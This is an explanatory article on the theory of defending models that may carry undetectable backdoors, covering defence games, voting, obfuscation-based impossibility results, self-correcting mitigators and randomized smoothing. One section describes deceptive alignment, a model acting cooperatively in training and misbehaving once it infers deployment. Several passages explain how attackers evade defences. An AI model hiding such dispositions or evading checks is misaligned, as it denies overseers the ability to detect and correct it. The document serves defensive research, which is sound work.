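| After an incident, the auditor learned a trigger rule from 2,000 labelled inputs | "On new inputs from the same source, our rule catches 96% of triggers and wrongly flags 1% of other inputs." | "The model has no other triggers." |
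| The auditor found a phrase that makes the model misbehave | "This phrase caused the behaviour in 190 of 200 trials." | "Someone planted a backdoor." |

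## Defending a model that may contain an undetectable backdoor

A bank that suspects its model has a backdoor but can't find one can keep using the model while checking each input as it arrives and refusing those that look like triggers. It can also process the model's answers so that a backdoor has no effect, without learning whether there was one. The theorems on undetectable backdoors don't rule out either approach, because they concern an auditor who examines the model before seeing any trigger.

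### A game about a single input

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game in which the defender receives a model and one input and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. The models are functions from a known class F that return 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
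2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. The two functions must give different answers on x*, but may differ on at most a fraction ε of the inputs that D produces.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*.
5. The defender has white-box access to the function it received. It can also draw more inputs from D and label them with that function. It then accepts or rejects.

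The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one, so a defender who guesses at random wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

### Why chance has to pick the trigger

The order of the first three steps is essential. Christiano and his co-authors show this with a class of functions that each output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. The VC dimension of this class is only 1, so it should be easy to defend.

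Suppose the attacker could choose f after seeing x*. It would let f be the lock that x* opens and f* be a lock that some other random code opens. These two locks disagree on only two codes. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would receive a random lock and a random code that almost certainly doesn't open it, so it could only guess. The attacker would have removed an existing backdoor rather than planted one, because the original function treated x* as special.

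In the actual game, f is already fixed when chance draws x*, so x* almost certainly doesn't open f's lock. To change the answer on x*, the attacker has to use a lock that x* does open. The defender can then reject whenever x* opens the lock, and it will almost always be right.

An attacker who could pick the trigger would have the same advantage. The attacker could take two functions that agree on nearly all inputs, call either one the original, and use an input on which they differ as the trigger.

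### Prediction and voting

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best confidence it can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where d is the VC dimension of F and Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore succeeds when ε is small compared with 1/d.

The method adapts the voting learner that Hanneke and colleagues designed for poisoned data. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains many new models on separate samples of these labeled inputs, and rejects if most of the new models disagree with the suspect function on the input the defender was given. Each sample must be small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs on which f and f* differ.

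For d = 10^6 and ε = 10^-8, the proof uses samples of about 1/(5ε), or 20 million inputs, so each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an input that the attacker changed. The best learners' average error is at most d divided by the sample size, which is 5%. The majority is therefore wrong about at most 10% of inputs, and the defender rejects a clean pair at most 10% of the time. For a backdoored pair, some samples may also be spoiled, which raises the bound on the chance of missing the trigger to 20%. Overall, the defender wins at least 85% of games. The defender needs about 2,000 models to make the remaining error from the vote negligible, which means labelling 40 billion inputs.

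No method could win more than about 99.5% of the time against every attacker with these values of d and ε. For example, a class might allow every possible labelling of a million rare inputs, each with probability 10^-8. The trigger would then be one of these inputs 1% of the time. If the attacker labelled them at random in f and then reversed the label of x*, the defender would see a random label whether or not it had been reversed, and would be wrong half the time in those cases. The best achievable win rate for this d and ε is between 85% and 99.5%, depending on the class.

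| Fraction changed, ε | Guaranteed wins | Wins that no method can exceed for some class |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-10 | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 10^-8 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 10^-7 | 50% (guessing) | 95% |
| 10^-6 | 50% (guessing) | 50% |

In this game, a backdoor that changes fewer answers is easier to flag, even though it is harder to find by testing the whole model. To change very few answers, the attacker has to choose a function that is unusual for its class, and a model trained on ordinary inputs is unlikely to reproduce those changes.

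These figures look better than they would in use because step 4 flips a fair coin, whereas real triggers are rare. The false-alarm rate therefore matters most. Few customers would use a service that refused up to 10% of ordinary requests. The service could instead return the majority's answer whenever it differs from the suspect model's, which does no harm when both answers are acceptable.

### Defenders with limited time

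The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask which classes are efficiently defendable, meaning that a polynomial-time defender can reach any desired confidence once ε is below some inverse polynomial. They prove that every efficiently PAC-learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender uses the same vote, with an efficient learner in place of the exponential one.

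The converse fails, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. In a large class of random functions, any two differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no f* close enough to f, so the defender can accept everything, even though no efficient algorithm can learn the class. A less trivial example adds one exception to each function and lists it in the function's description. The attacker can now plant a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether its input is the listed exception.

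For general polynomial-size circuits, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker's original function f computes random-looking answers from a secret key. To make f*, the attacker "punctures" the key at x*. The punctured key still gives the right answer everywhere else but reveals nothing about the answer at x*. The attacker then writes in the wrong answer for x* and obfuscates the program to hide the special case. Without the original key, an efficient defender can't tell whether the answer written in for x* is the right one or its opposite, so it can do only negligibly better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would still win by voting, since f and f* differ on a single input.

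Circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so this result rules out an efficient defence that works for every possible network. It doesn't show that networks produced by ordinary training can't be defended. As Kaneko points out, the construction also requires an attacker who chooses the function directly, not one who can only poison labels.

### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and outputs the label at the leaf it reaches. For trees of polynomial size with uniformly random inputs, the defender runs the tree once on the input it received, counts the tests along the way, and rejects the input if there were too many. This requires no samples or learning.

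A leaf k questions deep receives a fraction 2^-k of all inputs. Suppose x* reaches a leaf after a questions in f and b questions in f*. Every input with the same answers to all these questions reaches the same two leaves, so f and f* disagree on at least a fraction 2^-(a+b) of inputs. If ε = 10^-8, a + b must be at least 27.

In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most 1,000/2^14, or about 6%, of random inputs need 14 or more questions. Because x* is drawn at random after f is fixed, a is 13 or less in at least about 94% of games, and b is then at least 14. A defender who rejects whenever an input takes 14 or more questions therefore wins at least about 94% of games, using one evaluation of the tree.

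Christiano and colleagues call this defence "mechanistic" because it uses how the function reaches its answer, not only the answer. They would like to find such defences for richer classes, but an example by Thomas Read shows that a backdoor in a logical formula can escape a natural check. The check flags any input that sends an unusual combination of values to some gate, the basic unit of a formula. Read constructed a backdoored formula that differs from the original on one input, yet every gate in it receives every combination of values at least one time in eight, so the trigger sends no unusual combination to any gate.

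### A model that waits for deployment

The motivation for this game was deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model cooperates when there are signs that it is in training and stops cooperating when those signs are missing. In the analogy, D is the training distribution, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is a deceptive model that behaves almost identically to f in training, and x* is an input on which f* misbehaves because it identifies the input as coming from deployment.

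The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the researchers did this work, argues that the condition on ε is plausible here. If the two models disagreed on much more than a 1/d fraction of training inputs, such inputs would have appeared often during training, which would have corrected the behaviour. This assumes that training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is similar to d for neural networks. Taken literally, the theorem would then imply that deceptive behaviour is detectable, at least by a defender with unlimited time.

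The analogy fails at step 2 because nobody draws the trigger at random in deceptive alignment. The inputs on which the model misbehaves depend on its own reasoning. Voting works by training on samples that probably miss the trigger, which is not guaranteed to remove a disposition that affects how the model reasons in general. Retraining could also produce more deceptive models, since ordinary training produced the first one. ARC concludes that the voting defence probably exploits the flaw in the analogy.

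Mechanistic defences might transfer better. If a defender could recognise the process by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training, the defender could flag inputs on which that process is active. But the only worked-out defence of this kind is for decision trees.

A developer also has information that the defender in the game lacks. In the circuit construction, a defender who had the attacker's original key could easily recognise the trigger. Developers can observe the whole training process, and ARC suggests that this might make detection possible even if the finished model is hard to interpret. This is a reason to study games in which the defender receives the training history, but no one has yet proved that the history is enough to detect the backdoor.

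### Correcting a faulty calculator

A defender can clean a model without deciding whether a given input is a trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The method comes from 1980s work on programs that correct their own errors.

Their introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results, which cancels u. For n = 1,000, x = 370, y = 850 and u = 500, the three answers should be 870, 350 and 220, which is 370 + 850 modulo 1,000. All three are correct about 61% of the time (0.85^3). If the user repeats this with 101 different values of u, the correct answer gets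 a majority about 99% of the time, even though the user never finds out which inputs P gets wrong.

This version works because the errors are scattered at random. An attacker could defeat it by corrupting every calculation whose first number is 370, a tiny share of all calculations. A version that resists attackers must make each question uniformly random by itself, so that its distribution doesn't depend on the input the attacker targets.

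*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes from an MIT lecture by Neekon Vafa, explains how to do this when the correct answers come from a polynomial over a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. For an input x*, the defender picks a random direction b and queries the suspect model at x* + b, x* + 2b and so on, up to x* + (d + 1)b, where d is now the degree of the polynomial. Along this line the correct answers follow a polynomial in one variable, so d + 1 of them determine its value at x*.

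For example, suppose the correct answer is 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 7 modulo 101, and the attacker has planted a wrong answer at (10, 20). The defender picks b = (4, 9) at random and queries the model at (14, 29) and (18, 38). The answers are 93 and 49. Because the function is linear, its value at (10, 20) is 2 × 93 − 49 = 137, which is 36 modulo 101. The defender gets this correct answer without querying the model at (10, 20). Each query was equally likely to be any of the 10,201 possible inputs, so if the model is wrong on at most one input in six, both answers are right at least two-thirds of the time. Repetition then makes an error very unlikely.

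### What counts as clean

Most prediction tasks have no exact formula, so a defender can't hope to recover the correct answer to every question. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require instead that the attacker's choices have almost no influence on the result. Their defender, which they call a mitigator, can query the suspect model and may also have some honest labelled examples. It is secure for a family of data distributions if:

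- for every distribution D in the family, there is a "canonical" source of clean, accurate models
- such that for every sufficiently accurate model the attacker might supply, the mitigator's output is accurate and nearly the same as a draw from that source.

This definition fixes the canonical source before the attacker's model, so the source can't depend on that model. Alam and Saalmann express the same idea with a simulator, an algorithm that has access to the data distribution but not the suspect model. The mitigator is secure if, on every input, its answer has almost the same distribution as the simulator's.

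A tax authority might buy a model to screen returns for fraud from a supplier who has hidden a list of favoured taxpayers in it. A secure mitigator would treat those taxpayers almost exactly as it would if the supplier had been honest. Some of its answers might still be wrong, but the supplier couldn't choose who benefits from the errors.

The definition's only assumption about the suspect model is that it is accurate on average, which the client can check with a modest number of honest examples. The definition also assumes that the data belong to the right family, which the client may be unable to check. The mitigator must use far fewer resources than training a new model would, because otherwise the client could discard the suspect model and train a new one.

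### Global and local mitigation

A global mitigator produces a whole clean model, while a local mitigator produces only the clean answer to one input, which can take much less work. The 2024 paper gives mitigators for three kinds of data, all with inputs drawn uniformly from a known set.

| Correct answers are close to | Type | Saving over learning from scratch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function | Global | Polynomial time for some functions that the best known learners handle only in quasi-polynomial time | The suspect model must be extremely accurate |
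| A linear function of n numbers | Local | No honest examples, and a number of queries that doesn't grow with n | Errors can grow by a factor of 20n |
| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | Local | No honest examples, and a number of queries proportional to d | Errors can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d |

**Fourier-heavy functions.** Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends only on whether some group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least τ in size. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits. The mitigator queries the suspect model to find the parities with large weights, then discards the model and estimates the weights from honest examples.

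The attacker can't change the list of parities without making the model noticeably inaccurate. If τ = 0.3 and the squared errors of both the suspect model and the best heavy function are at most 0.0025, each weight in the suspect model is within 0.1 of its value in that function. Weights that are zero in the heavy function are then at most 0.1 in the suspect model, and the others are at least 0.2, so every acceptable model produces the same list.

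The accuracy requirement becomes severe for larger problems. The paper's main example of a saving is for yes-or-no functions of n bits with degree log n, where τ is 2/n. With n = 1,000, the theorem requires the suspect model to err on at most about one input in 36 million.

**Linear functions.** Over the real numbers, evenly spaced points on a line through x* may fall outside the permitted inputs, and they no longer have the right distribution. The mitigator has to choose two points that lie on a line with x* and are each uniformly distributed on their own. Their distance from the centre should not be drawn uniformly, because that would put half of the points within half the radius, and in a 100-dimensional ball that region holds only a fraction 2^-100 of the volume.

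The two points usually lie far from x*, so small errors there become large ones at x*. With 100 input features, a model that is within $1 of the right price on most houses might yield clean prices guaranteed only to within $2,000. The attacker can still choose the price within that margin. If the noise in the honest data isn't malicious, an improved mitigator uses some honest examples to remove this systematic bias. Its errors grow by a factor of about n^0.9, or 63 for 100 features, ignoring constants.

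For polynomials with n = 100 and d = 2, the factor (nd²)^d is 160,000 before constants. Goldwasser, Shafer and their co-authors prove that growth of order n^Ω(d) is unavoidable in a closely related setting where the mitigator must recover the true polynomial.

A defense has to assume that the correct answers have some structure. If they were a table of random bits, knowing some entries would give no information about the rest, and a suspect model that a client can only query would be no more useful than a source of labelled examples. An earlier result by Feldman implies that black-box mitigation also can't do much better than ordinary learning if it has to work for every distribution of inputs.

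### Why nearby inputs are not enough

Randomized smoothing is a simpler defence that also asks the model about altered inputs. It adds random noise to an input many times and returns the most common answer. If a fraction p of the noisy copies get that answer and the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed answer stays the same for every input within a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, R is about 0.64. This can stop a backdoor whose key holder flips the answer by changing an input slightly, provided the change is smaller than R. More noise extends the protection until the noisy copies no longer resemble the input and accuracy suffers.

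Smoothing relies on the model being right about most inputs near x*. An attacker who wants a particular loan application approved can train the model to approve every similar application too. The model then approves all the noisy copies, so smoothing returns approval with high confidence. If one in a million of the applications the bank receives is this similar, the model's accuracy falls by at most 0.0001 percentage points, which is too little for any realistic test to detect.

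Self-correction avoids this because it queries the model on inputs spread over the whole set of possible inputs. To influence the result, the attacker would have to corrupt the model's behavior on a sizeable share of them, which an ordinary accuracy test would detect. But smoothing is much easier to use, because it works with any model and needs no formula for the data.

### Comparing the two games

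The two groups published their work within months of each other in 2024 and made nearly opposite assumptions.

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data distribution? | The attacker | Nature, from a family with known structure |
| Who chooses the input? | Chance | The attacker |
| What can the defender see? | The model's full description, and inputs labelled by that model | The model's answers to queries, and in some cases honest labelled examples |
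| Can the correct labels be noisy? | No, they match a function in the class exactly | Yes |
| What must the defender achieve? | Tell whether the model's answer on this input has changed | Give an accurate answer that the attacker barely influences |

An attacker who wants a particular loan approved chooses the input, so the bank needs the guarantee in the right-hand column. The bank gets it only if repayment follows something like a linear formula, and in that case it could probably train its own model cheaply. The left-hand column allows much richer models but covers only attackers whose method works for a randomly chosen applicant. Neither theorem covers an attacker who picks the trigger and supplies a model for data with no known structure.

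### Detection and mitigation for generated text

Voting flags a trigger by comparing the suspect model's answer with an independent one. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) shows that this comparison can fail when a question has many good answers. The paper studies an honest developer whose model faces malicious inputs, such as jailbreaks, so its game doesn't include backdoors. Defence by detection requires the developer to flag any input on which the model errs, while defence by mitigation lets the developer instead spend extra effort on the input and give a correct answer.

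For classification, a developer can turn a detector into a mitigator by returning the model's own answer along with any flag, and can turn a mitigator into a detector by flagging each input where the mitigator's answer differs from the model's. The second conversion works because two different labels can't both be correct. It doesn't work for a task like writing a short poem, where two models will write different poems and the difference isn't evidence that either has failed.

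Gluch and Goldwasser prove that for some generative tasks this gap can't be closed. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task for which a developer can defend a model by mitigation but not by detection. Questions in this task have levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to a question at level k is itself a question at about level k + √k. An attacker can feed the model's answers back to it until it reaches a question that the model can't answer. Encryption hides the level of difficulty, so no efficient detector can tell the hard question from the others. A mitigator can still answer it by using some fresh data, on the order of a thousand examples if training took a million.

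A later version of the work measures computation instead of examples and reaches a similar result. On the constructed task, every fixed model with a given training budget can be attacked, but a defender who spends about the square root of that budget after seeing the input can answer reliably. This fits reports that reasoning models resist attacks better when they reason for longer, but the task is artificial. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues, which tested defences that do extra computation on each input and found that none improved on fixed models under adaptive attacks.

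Gluch and Goldwasser note that detection and mitigation might not be equivalent, even for classification, if the trainer is malicious. Having multiple good answers would also affect the voting defence, since 2,000 retrained chatbots would rarely write the same reply. ARC suggests reading a model's output one bit at a time and ignoring unimportant differences such as phrasing. Someone would then have to decide which differences to ignore, and an attacker could hide harmful behaviour in them.

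### The distance to language models

The numbers in the voting theorem are also far from realistic. If d is about 8 billion, the proof guarantees 85% only when the attacker changes at most one answer in 800 billion, and each of the 2,000 new models would train on 160 billion labelled inputs. But bounds based on VC dimension are loose for neural networks, and ARC points out that a learning-based defence would benefit whenever real learners do better than the bounds suggest. Nobody has established how well a practical version would work against an attacker who prepared for it.

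To use self-correction, a defender would need to turn one question into several others that look like ordinary random questions, and then work out the original answer from the replies. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language allows this, that is, whether it is "randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way". Paraphrasing isn't enough, because the paraphrases of a question all have the same meaning. An attacker whose trigger depends on meaning can therefore corrupt the answers to all of them, as with smoothing.

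Goldwasser, Shafer and their co-authors (2024) treat the suspect model as a black box. They suggest that a defender who could read the weights or knew the model's architecture might find other forms of self-correction that assume less about the data.
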